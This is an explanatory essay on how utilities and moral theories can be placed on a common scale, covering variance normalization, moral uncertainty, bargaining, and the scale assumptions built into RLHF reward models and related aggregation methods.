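1. Take two options whose utilities for Bob differ by d. Adding Bob moves the group's comparison of these options by about pd towards the one he prefers.
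2. This changes the group's choice only if the other option was ahead by less than pd. For small p, the probability of such a near tie is about kpd, where k is a constant. Since we know nothing about the group, k is the same for every pair of options. (We can ignore near ties between three or more options, because their probability is proportional to p².)
3. Averaging over all pairs, Bob's chance of deciding the outcome is proportional to the mean absolute difference between two options.
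4. When Bob does decide the outcome, he gains d. His expected gain from a pair is therefore about kpd². The average of d² over pairs drawn at random is twice the variance, so his overall expected gain is proportional to his variance.

For example, Bob's utilities for E and F differ by 10, and his utilities for A and B differ by 4. He is 2.5 times as likely to decide between E and F as between A and B, and he gains 2.5 times as much if he does, so his expected gain is 6.25 times as large.

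We should equalize the variance of people's utilities if an equal say means an equal expected gain, and the mean absolute difference if it means an equal chance of deciding the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find expected gain the more natural interpretation, because getting your way about a pinprick matters less than getting your way about a million deaths.

But comparing Alice's expected gain with Bob's requires a common unit, which is what we were looking for. The proof avoids circularity by measuring gains in the same rescaled units we use for choosing. If we multiply Bob's utilities by t, we multiply both his chance of deciding the outcome and the size of his gain by t, so his expected gain is multiplied by t². Only one positive value of t gives him the same expected gain as everyone else. This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't give us independent evidence that a rescaled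 gain of 1 matters as much to Alice as to Bob.

The two arguments support four rules between them, and these rules don't all choose the same option for Alice and Bob.

| What we equalize | Alice's value | Bob's value | Worth of one of Alice's units in Bob's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 10 | A and C |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 3.67 | 7.3 | A and C |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 3.32 | 6.6 | F |
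| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | F |

Variance is the only choice that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best. But each argument supports variance only with an extra assumption, which someone who prefers one of the other rules could reject and still accept the idea of equal say.

The voting argument is also about the influence each person has *before* we know anything about other people's preferences. If it turns out that nearly everyone else wants A, Bob will almost never decide the outcome, even though his utilities have the same variance as theirs.

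Nor does equal say imply that people's preferences are equally strong. We might know that one person wants everything far more intensely than anyone else, and still reduce her influence because it would be unfair to let her decide everything. Or we might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and use equal say as a way to reach a decision anyway. The idea fits both of these purposes. It is less clear that it could tell us how strong people's preferences really are, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about that. (Sepielli objects that fairness is something we owe to people, so the idea is even harder to apply to moral theories.)

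### Caring about only a few options

Suppose there are 100 options with equal weights. Carla wants one of them and is indifferent among the rest. David likes 50 and dislikes the other 50, with no further preferences. If each person's utilities are scaled to a range of 1, the gap between liked and disliked options is 1 for both. If they are scaled to a variance of 1, David's gap is 2 and Carla's is about 10.

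Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe this in terms of credit. Everyone starts with equal utilities for all the options and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving those utilities apart. Carla spends all of hers on one option, so she has a large influence on whether it wins and none on the choice among the other 99.

That gives people a reason to hide some of their preferences. Suppose Alice still reports utilities of 1 for A and 0 for F, but claims that B, C, D and E are all worth 0.5 to her. Her standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.29, which widens the rescaled gap between A and F from 2 to about 3.5. A now wins with a total of 1.13, followed by B and D with 0.60 each, and F falls to −0.22.

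MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, note that a moral theory can't misreport anything because it isn't an agent. A person who misrepresents a theory to herself deceives only herself. This answers the objection about misreporting when we are combining theories, but not people's preferences.

### One menu or all decisions?

Narrow normalization calculates the variance over the options on the current menu, while broad normalization calculates it over all the decisions we might face. If B and D become unavailable in our example, narrow normalization makes one of Alice's units worth about 8.5 of Bob's instead of 6.6, so A and C beat F. Removing two losing options therefore changes the winner, which is the same defect we found when rescaling ranges over the menu.

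Giving everyone's utilities the same variance can also produce the same kind of cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with an example of someone who is unsure which of three moral theories is true.

| Confidence in the theory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, any method that equalizes a statistic makes the gap between them the same size for every theory, so the option backed by more total confidence wins. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%.

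If we instead calculate the variance once, over all three options with equal weights, the theories already have equal variances. The weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C beats B and A however many options are available, and there is no cycle.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad normalization for this reason and because it allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to lie, for example, may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian, but narrow normalization gives both theories the same variance in that decision, as in every other.

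In their book, published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, although two of the three also worked on the paper. They give two main reasons. First, it offers a principled solution to "infectious incomparability", where a theory that can't compare two options prevents us from comparing them at all, however little confidence we have in that theory. Second, it is easier to use, because the broad version requires us to know where an option stands among all possible options, and we usually have no idea. The paper accepts this difficulty but replies that a rule can determine which choice is correct without being easy to follow.

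In response to the complaint about Kant, MacAskill and colleagues also argue that if there is no fact about how two theories' values compare, there is no fact that a decision has higher stakes on one of them, so narrow normalization can't misrepresent it. The usual worry about cyclical preferences is that someone could exploit a person who has them by getting her to pay for each of a series of swaps that leaves her where she started. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this, citing Arif Ahmed's argument that such a person can avoid being exploited. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that Ahmed's defence fails if the person can reason backwards, even minimally, from the choices she will face later.

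### Choosing the weights

For broad normalization we need to know how much weight each possible option gets. Alice's and Bob's preferences don't tell us, and the weights can determine the winner. Suppose E and F share a total weight of w equally, and the other four options share the rest equally. Alice's standard deviation is still 0.5, but Bob's variance is now

4(1 − w) + 25w = 4 + 21w.

F wins if Bob's standard deviation is less than 3.5, which happens when w is below about 39%. With equal weights, w is 33%, so F wins. If E and F had a weight of 25% each, A and C would win.

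The weights could be the probabilities that a person currently assigns to the options. But these change as she learns things and makes decisions, so the exchange rate would change too. She might then have to choose an option knowing she would regret it as soon as she chose it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead use her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. This never changes, but it may differ between people, so we have to pick one prior for everybody to combine their utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that differing probabilities cause trouble for any attempt to combine preferences, because a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't always have coherent preferences and also respect its members' unanimous ones.

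Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now depends on what her probabilities were in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that nobody has given an independent reason for using these weights, which were added to make the rule work.

The choice matters in Sophie's case, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use against equal ranges. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids options that carry half the total weight. Under equal variances, Sophie may then lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is below about 200 lives. It exceeds that limit if the two utilitarian extremes of ten billion lives have a combined weight of just one in a quadrillion. So variance normalization gives the answer they want only if such extremes get almost no weight.

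### Unlimited utilities

Weights do let us handle some people who have no best option. Suppose that options 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that Alice's utility for option n is n. Her utilities have an infinite range, but their weighted mean and variance are both 2, because the higher utilities have such small weights.

This doesn't work if the utilities grow too fast. Suppose Bob's utilities for the same options are √2, 2, 2√2, 4 and so on, each √2 times the one before. The square of each utility multiplied by its weight is 1, and the sum of infinitely many 1s is infinite. Bob's mean is about 2.4, but his variance is infinite. As we include more options, we have to divide his utilities by ever larger numbers, and his influence on the choice between the first two options approaches zero.

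MacAskill and colleagues claim only that variance normalization works for many unlimited theories, which is more than equalizing ranges can handle. Equalizing the mean absolute difference would work in even more cases, including Bob's.

### Counting the same option twice

Suppose there are two ways of doing F, and Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them. If we list them separately and give all seven options equal weight, one of Alice's units is worth 7.1 of Bob's instead of 6.6. That is above 7, so counting F twice makes it lose to A and C.

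MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. Dividing one option into two identical versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory would lose influence when we equalized the variances again. They solve this by dividing the option's weight between the two versions. An option with a weight of 1/6, for example, could become two versions with a weight of 1/12 each, which leaves every mean and variance unchanged.

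Gustafsson accepts that this works when we describe one option in more detail, but not when a new option becomes available that is just as good as an old one. Specifying whether a switch is flipped left or right divides one option in two. Installing a second switch adds an option, and the two switches together have more prior probability than the first one had alone. The second switch therefore changes the variances on the narrow version, although it gives nobody anything new to want. The broad version avoids this because its list of possible options already included the second switch.

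### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson has a more serious objection to narrow normalization. Suppose you have 50% confidence in each of two moral theories, T₁ and T₂. You are about to read an argument that will raise your confidence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. The choice you will face depends on which theory the argument supports.

| | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
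|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports T₁: go up | 5 | 1 |
| If the argument supports T₁: go down | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument supports T₂: go up | 1 | 5 |
| If the argument supports T₂: go down | 4 | 4 |

When there are only two options, narrow normalization makes the gap in value between them the same size under each theory, so you follow whichever theory you have more confidence in. You therefore go up in both cases.

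Suppose T₁ is true. The probability that the argument supports it is 0.6, so going up in both cases has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down in both cases is certain to be worth 4. The figures are the same if T₂ is true. So you can see before reading the argument that your plan is worse than the alternative on both theories. This conclusion doesn't require comparing a value on T₁ with a value on T₂, so someone who thinks the theories are incomparable has to accept it too.

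Because it may seem odd that the values at stake depend on which theory the argument supports, Gustafsson gives a second version in which a coin toss determines them. Going down is worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the coin determines which. Following the more credible theory is then worth 5.3 on each theory, less than the 6 from always going down.

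You could avoid the bad plan by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that you would then have to ignore the new argument after reading it, and that your choice would depend on options you can no longer reach. He also sees no reason to give the moment of planning special authority over later moments.

Broad normalization is a better reply. If we calculate the variance over all four options in the table, weighted equally, the theories already have equal variances. If the argument supports T₁, going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down is worth 4, so you go down. The same is true if it supports T₂. More generally, Gustafsson concedes that maximizing expected value never leads to a plan that is worse on every theory, provided that the exchange rate between the theories stays the same throughout, as it does with a fundamental prior.

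He would still say that a prior from the past shouldn't affect what you do now. But he also thinks that any exchange rate between theories is somewhat arbitrary, and that maximizing expected value with an arbitrary rate might still be the best approach. If so, the arbitrariness of the prior isn't a problem specific to broad variance normalization. Other methods can also avoid these plans by keeping the exchange rate constant, such as equalizing ranges over a fixed list of options, or picking a rate at random and never changing it.

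## Can rival moral theories be measured on one scale?

Equalizing ranges or variances gives moral theories a common unit whether or not they already had one. Some philosophers think that moral theories often do share a unit, so that a reason on one theory can be stronger than a reason on a rival theory. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes someone who thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but might be gravely wrong. She seems to have some reason to avoid meat, and the graver the possible wrong, the stronger the reason.

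The usual way to make this precise is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. If pᵢ is her confidence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A according to that theory, she chooses the option with the highest value of

p₁CW₁(A) + p₂CW₂(A) + … + pₙCWₙ(A).

When she compares A with B, theory i contributes pᵢ(CWᵢ(A) − CWᵢ(B)). Each theory's zero cancels but its unit doesn't, as when we add up people's utilities. The rule therefore requires us to compare differences in choice-worthiness across theories, but not levels, so we never have to decide whether A is more choice-worthy on one theory than on another.

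### Average and total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. The sum and the average are equal in a world with one person, so it seems natural to put the theories on a common scale by treating a one-unit gain for that person as equally important on both.

The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, considers a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, it falls to 0.5, while total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion. If the average and total views are scaled to agree about one-person worlds, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. Someone should then approve the policy unless she is more than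 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

We could instead align the theories on a world with N people. Giving one person an extra unit of well-being raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N. To make these gains equal, we multiply the average view's values by N.

| Population used to align the theories | Loss on the average view | Gain on the total view | Confidence in the total view needed to approve the policy |
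|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 billion | 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion | 1/3 |
| 24 billion | 12 billion | 6 billion | 2/3 |
| 1 million billion | 500,000 billion | 6 billion | 99.999% |

With a small reference population, the total view determines almost every real choice, while with an enormous one the average view does. MacAskill and colleagues run into the same problem when they consider aligning theories on choices that affect only the agent, such as whether to have a cup of tea. The pleasure of the tea adds less to the average the more people there are, so we still have to pick a population size.

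Hedden points out that no choice of unit stops one theory from swamping the other, even if the theories are aligned at the population before the policy. With the theories aligned at 6 billion, halving average happiness always counts as a loss of 3 billion on the average view, but the gain on the total view depends on how many people the policy adds. If the population grew to 6 trillion instead of 24 billion, a confidence of just over 0.1% in the total view would be enough to approve the policy.

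MacAskill and colleagues don't regard swamping as a reason to reject a comparison, and they report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are likewise inclined to accept that the total view swamps the average view. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this unlikely hypothesis dominated the expected value of the test, but nobody would conclude from this that destroying the planet would be less bad. The analogy explains why we should give more weight to a theory on which more is at stake, but it doesn't determine which row of the table we should use.

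### The case against comparison

Hudson, Gracely, and Gustafsson and Torpman deny that we can ever compare differences in choice-worthiness between theories. Broome thinks that we almost never can, and gives average and total utilitarianism as an example.

The most general argument for this view uses the uniqueness theorem. Suppose a moral theory consists only of a ranking of gambles that satisfies the expected-utility axioms. We can then multiply the theory's values by a million without changing the theory, so no comparison between its values and another theory's is meaningful.

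If rival moral theories share no common unit of value, expected choice-worthiness is undefined for someone who is unsure which of them is true. She can still reject an option that is worse on every theory she takes seriously, but that rarely settles what she should do. Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, a rule on which she should follow the theory she is most confident in. The rule needs no common unit, but it ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Suppose she has 51% confidence in a theory on which eating meat is slightly better than not eating it, and 49% in a theory on which it is as bad as murder. Under the rule, she should eat meat.

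The rule also leads to the plan that Gustafsson later used against narrow variance normalization, to go up regardless of which theory the argument supports. So even someone who refuses to compare theories can end up with a plan that is worse according to both.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the uniqueness argument would rule out some comparisons that seem obvious. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is a much more serious wrong than if they don't. We also understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination.

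A sceptic could say that such claims are only about rank. For example, James might rank extramarital sex between jaywalking and lying, while Jane ranks it between lying and murder. But claims about rank alone would give us no reason to weigh one theory's verdict against another's, and such weighing often seems right. This is some evidence that we have differences in mind and not just ranks, although the sceptic can still say that we are confused.

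### Theories with something in common

Tarsney looks for comparisons in what theories share. He imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is valuable too. On one theory only pleasure matters. On the other, both do, and he defines a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on that theory. If Clara has confidence p in the first theory, an option's expected value is

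pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

Suppose one holiday offers 10 units of pleasure and another offers 6 of pleasure and 5 of beauty. If p is 0.5, the second is worth 8.5 and she should choose the first. If p is 0.1, the second is worth 10.5 and she should choose the second.

This works because Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so pleasure can serve as a fixed point. This requires the theories to attribute the same value to pleasure for the same reasons. They may not, as in Tarsney's example of someone who thinks that if only pleasure matters, its value is independent of anyone's attitudes, but that if other things matter too, value comes from whatever we happen to care about. A unit of pleasure might not be worth the same in both cases.

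A third theory can connect two that have nothing in common. If Clara also took seriously a theory on which only beauty matters, she could compare it with the pleasure theory by using the exchange rate of the theory that values both. But bridges of this kind can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is unsure between three theories:

- On the first, one unit of pleasure is worth one unit of knowledge.
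- On the second, one unit of knowledge is worth one unit of beauty.
- On the third, one unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

If each good keeps its value from theory to theory, one unit of pleasure is worth two.

According to MacAskill and colleagues, Tarsney replies that a good keeps its value only when other things are equal, and that anyone whose exchange rates conflict needs a belief that explains why some good is worth more on one theory than on another. They object that this assumes people must have beliefs about how theories compare, which the sceptic denies. The objection is fair if Tarsney is explaining what makes comparisons true, but he says in the article that he only wants to show they are sometimes possible. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), he goes further and bases all comparisons on the content of the theories, including their explanations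 of why things have value.

Matching the structure of two theories is less reliable than matching their content. Andrew Sepielli suggested that if two theories agree on a ratio of differences among three options, we can assume they agree on the differences themselves. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. On both theories, saving two 16-year-olds, who would each live for nine more years, is twice as good as saving one. Each rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, so one prioritarian unit should equal nine utilitarian units. If the two people are 64 instead, each rescue is still worth 9 on the first theory but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the second, so one prioritarian unit should equal about 16.5 utilitarian units, which contradicts the first result.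 Sepielli has abandoned the proposal.

### The same ranking with more at stake

MacAskill and colleagues hold that a moral theory is more than a ranking of gambles. They imagine a woman who values her friends' welfare more than strangers' because she thinks friendship adds moral value. She then decides that everyone's welfare counts equally, a conclusion she could reach in two ways.

| | Value of helping a friend | Value of helping a stranger |
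|---|---|---|
| Her former view | 10 | 1 |
| Friendship adds no value | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone counts as a friend | 10 | 10 |

The last two views rank all options and gambles in the same way, but every difference is ten times as large on the last one. MacAskill and colleagues call the last view an amplified version of the other. Multiplying a theory's values by 10 can therefore turn it into a different theory. They want the numbers to represent the size of the differences as well as the ranking, so they accept fewer transformations as admissible.

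Amplification affects what she should do if she is still unsure which theory is right. Suppose she has 20% confidence in one of the equal-welfare views and 80% in a theory that makes breaking a promise as bad as her former view made helping a stranger good. She can help a stranger only by breaking a promise. If friendship adds no value, the expected gain from breaking the promise is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so she should keep it. If everyone counts as a friend, the expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so she should break it.

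They also point to differences that don't involve choices. On the last view, she has two reasons to save a stranger: his welfare and her relationship to him. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed if she concluded that friendship adds no value, but not if she concluded that strangers matter as much as friends.

Sceptics can accept that these views explain the value of welfare differently and still ask why one involves ten times as much value as the other. The factor of 10 comes from her former view, and it follows only if strangers kept the same value when she adopted one view and friends kept the same value when she adopted the other. Someone who never held the former view would have no obvious way to arrive at that figure.

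MacAskill and colleagues think the figure can still be correct, because in their view an option has an amount of choice-worthiness just as an object has a mass. We can ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another does, so we should be able to ask the same about moral theories and choice-worthiness. This explains what would make a comparison true, but not how we could find out whether it is. For any theory and any positive number k, there is a version of the theory amplified k times.

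They suggest dividing our confidence among these versions. A version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters about as much as it does under utilitarianism is far more plausible than one on which it matters a million times as much. But even 1% confidence in the million-fold version contributes 10,000 times as much to the expected value as full confidence in the ordinary version would.

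### Comparisons made by the agent

In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) holds that comparisons between theories result from an ideal deliberation about what an uncertain agent ought to do, guided by norms for forming beliefs. His account does not rely on amounts of choice-worthiness that exist independently of this deliberation.

For example, suppose that after such deliberation someone would approve Hedden's population policy exactly when her confidence in the total view is at least 1/3. At a confidence of 1/3, a third of the gain equals two thirds of the loss, so the gain is twice the loss, as in the second row of the population table. We found Carol's exchange rate between Alice and Bob in the same way, by asking which garden she wanted when she might become either of them.

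MacAskill and colleagues object to Jacob Ross's earlier proposal of this kind. They describe Kate, who is 80% confident that she may spend her money on herself and 20% confident in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems appropriate for her to give, but they think we judge this *because* more is at stake on Singer's view. If so, that judgment can't also be what makes the stakes higher. Riedener could reply that the judgment and the comparison emerge together from deliberation. He would then have to show that the norms of deliberation lead different people to the same exchange rate, or accept that the right rate varies from person to person.

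A related approach uses the strength of the agent's desires. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Nicholas Makins asks how much she would want an option on the supposition that a given theory is true.

Jennifer Carr questions whether we should start from theories at all. As she explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2022), an agent can divide her confidence directly among hypotheses about how choice-worthy each option really is. If u is the true choice-worthiness function, whatever it may be, the expected value of option A is

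Σ P(u(A) = λ) × λ,

where the sum runs over the possible values λ. There is only one function u, so the agent is in the same position as someone who is unsure how long a rod is.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that a morally uncertain person still needs a reason to express all her hypotheses in the same unit. Suppose someone doesn't know whether to eat fish and finds two formulas for evaluating his options, one by Peter Singer and one by W. D. Ross. He can ignore the theories behind the formulas, but he has no reason to think that a 5 means the same in both.

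Aboodi also gives a case where Carr's method works. A woman in a restaurant is unsure whether animal suffering matters much. She judges that if it doesn't, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it, which would disappoint her, is worth −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still worth −1 but eating it is worth −6. With equal confidence in both hypotheses, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid it. Her disappointment fixes the unit, as pleasure did for Clara. Aboodi notes that calling her hypotheses "theories" would make no difference, which suggests that Carr's method needs the same common ground as the methods it was meant to replace.

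Carr identifies a harder problem with theories that rank options without giving any ratios of differences. She doubts that many such theories are credible. A theory that ranks donating $5,000 to charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, should also imply that the bombing is *much* worse. For theories that do lack these ratios, she suggests using a set of choice-worthiness functions instead of one. If the functions differ on how large a gap is, the expected values may differ too, and in the most extreme cases we could rule out only options that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative.

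### What is a normalization for?

We might use a normalization to describe how theories really compare, to treat them fairly, or only to reach a decision. Range normalization is a poor way to describe how theories compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider one theory that values only humans and another that values all sentient creatures and counts an animal's life as worth half a human's.

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, with equal ranges |
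|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Someone who comes to care about animals will probably think that more is at stake than before, not that humans matter a fifth as much. Equal variances also reduce the value of humans on the theory that includes animals. These methods also compare theories that may be incomparable. Someone might think that pleasure and achievement are incomparable if both are valuable, but equal ranges would still force her to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only achievement.

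This objection doesn't apply if equal ranges are used for fairness. Ted Lockhart compared his version of the rule to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. The 20 in the table would then limit a theory's influence without measuring the value of humans. But if we already know how two theories compare, limiting their influence separately ignores that information.

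MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance normalization for theories that can't be compared with each other. If some theories can be compared, they keep those on their common scale and calculate the variance for the group. The animal theory can then have higher stakes than the humans-only theory, while the two are normalized as a group against, for example, a theory of rights that is comparable with neither.

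If we only want a workable decision, we don't need to defend the exchange rate between theories as true or fair. We might care more that it is easy to use and stays the same across decisions, because changing it can lead to plans that are worse according to every theory.

### Bargaining without a common unit

We can also reach a compromise without any exchange rate. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt model an uncertain agent as a group of negotiators, each committed to one theory. With two theories, a version of Nash's rule chooses the option with the highest value of

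(CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the values of the fallback on each theory and the exponents are the agent's confidence in the theories. As with Alice and Bob's garden, changing the unit on one side doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose someone has £100 to give away. She has 30% confidence in a theory on which only donations to animals matter and 70% in one on which only donations to humans matter, and each pound is worth the same as the last. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness sends all the money to animals if a pound for them is worth more than 7/3 as much as a pound for humans, and all of it to humans if it is worth less than that. Bargaining instead gives £30 to animals and £70 to humans, assuming that nobody gets any money if the negotiators fail to agree.

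Bargaining doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a fallback, which is the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. If the fallback gives humans £60 and animals nothing, only the other £40 is left to bargain over, and animals get 30% of that, or £12. An actual negotiation has a fallback because people can walk away, but moral theories can't, so we have to choose the fallback ourselves.

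We also have to decide which choices to bargain over together. Suppose someone has equal confidence in two moral theories and faces two yes-or-no decisions on which they disagree. The first decision matters nine times as much as the second on one theory, and the second matters nine times as much as the first on the other. If negotiators representing the theories bargain over both decisions at once, each can win the one that matters more to its theory and get 90% of what is at stake on that theory. If they have to settle each decision separately by coin toss, each can expect only 50%. These percentages are meaningful because each compares utility differences within one theory.

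Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is less likely to be dominated by a theory with tiny probability and enormous stakes, but they tentatively prefer maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Anyone who believes in amplified theories has a further reason to hesitate about bargaining, because multiplying a theory's values and its fallback by ten leaves the agreement unchanged, even if ten times as much is really at stake.

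## What do AI systems that combine preferences assume about scale?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show someone two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such answers to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a number called its reward. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. The rewards serve as utilities, but they come from how often people choose one response over another, not from choices among gambles.

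### What choices reveal about rewards

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the model, people choose response A half the time if the two responses have equal rewards, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

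If we add a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, the constant cancels from each difference and the predictions stay the same. People compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. So we can't learn from the choices whether a response has a positive reward, or whether a response to one prompt has a higher reward than a response to another. The constants don't affect the language model's training either, because they change its average reward by the same amount whatever it answers.

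Multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. If we double a difference of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time instead of 73%. We can solve it for the difference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so each unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, reward has a unit that we can't change without contradicting the data.

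This unit measures how consistently people choose, so it isn't the common unit we needed for adding their utilities. Suppose a person's utilities for two responses differ by d, and the difference in the formula is βd, where β describes how reliably she acts on her preferences. Someone with d = 6 and β = 0.5 chooses the better response 95% of the time, and so does someone with d = 0.5 and β = 6. We can't tell from their choices that the first cares twelve times as much as the second.

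A just noticeable difference, which someone detects 75% of the time, corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding up people's rewards is therefore close to Edgeworth's proposal to count noticeable steps, and is open to the same objections.

### Adding the rewards of two groups

Suppose one group chooses short answers over detailed ones 73% of the time, and a second group chooses detailed ones 85% of the time. The reward differences are 1 in favour of short answers and 1.73 in favour of detailed ones, so detailed answers have the higher total reward if we add them.

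Now suppose the researchers who survey the first group ask each question five times and record the majority answer. If the five answers are independent, the recorded choice is the short answer 88% of the time. The first group's reward difference rises to 1.95 and short answers win, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

As with Alice and Bob, adding the utilities requires only a common unit. We can get one from the choice data only if we assume that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences.

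*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices approximates the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. Developers who fit such a model are therefore averaging probabilities, not adding up rewards. Averaging limits the influence of strong preferences, since a choice probability can't exceed 100%.

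For example, let β be 5 for everyone. A tenth of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for B, and the rest have utility 0 for A and 0.05 for B. The average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.045 for B. The first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second 43.8%, so users overall choose A 49.3% of the time. B gets the higher reward, although its average utility is less than half of A's.

### How much average utility can this lose?

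Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst such loss. They define a method's distortion as the highest possible ratio between the best average utility available and the average utility that the method achieves. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. The proof resembles our example. A few people care a great deal about one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others, in proportions that make every response win half its comparisons. The data then give no hint of which response has the highest average utility.

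When training can change the language model without limit, RLHF's distortion is above this minimum but at most the minimum's square, which is 6.4 when β is 5. In practice, developers penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

To see how, let β be 10 and consider three responses.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
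|---|---|---|---|
| 2 users in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. If b beats c 0.0245% of the time and a beats c only 0.0223% of the time, b gets a higher reward than a. If the original language model hardly ever produces c, the penalty keeps the trained model from producing it, so the trained model learns to produce b rather than a, even though the average utility of b is 0.0002 and that of a is 0.1.

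Nash Learning from Human Feedback avoids this by not using rewards. It looks for a way of responding that wins at least half its comparisons against every alternative the limit allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the minimum in the formula, with or without the limit.

These results depend on assumptions about scale. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so that the consistency of a person's choices can measure the strength of their preferences. They also assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is weaker than giving everyone the same range, but it still requires a fixed zero, because distortion is a ratio of utilities, not of utility differences. In our first example, the higher average is 2.2 times the other. Adding 1 to every utility leaves the choices unchanged but raises the averages to 1.1 and 1.045, so the ratio falls to 1.05.

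### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting users into groups with similar preferences and fitting a reward model to each group, rather than using a single reward model for everyone. At every training step, their method finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

This is maximin, so it requires us to compare levels between groups. But each group's rewards are fixed only up to a constant.

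| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Response Y | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Response X, after adding 3 for group 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Response Y, after adding 3 for group 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Maximin chooses X in the first two rows and Y in the last two, although both pairs of rows fit the groups' choices equally well. If we subtracted 100 from all of group 1's rewards instead, group 1 would always be worst off, and group 2's rewards would not affect the choice.

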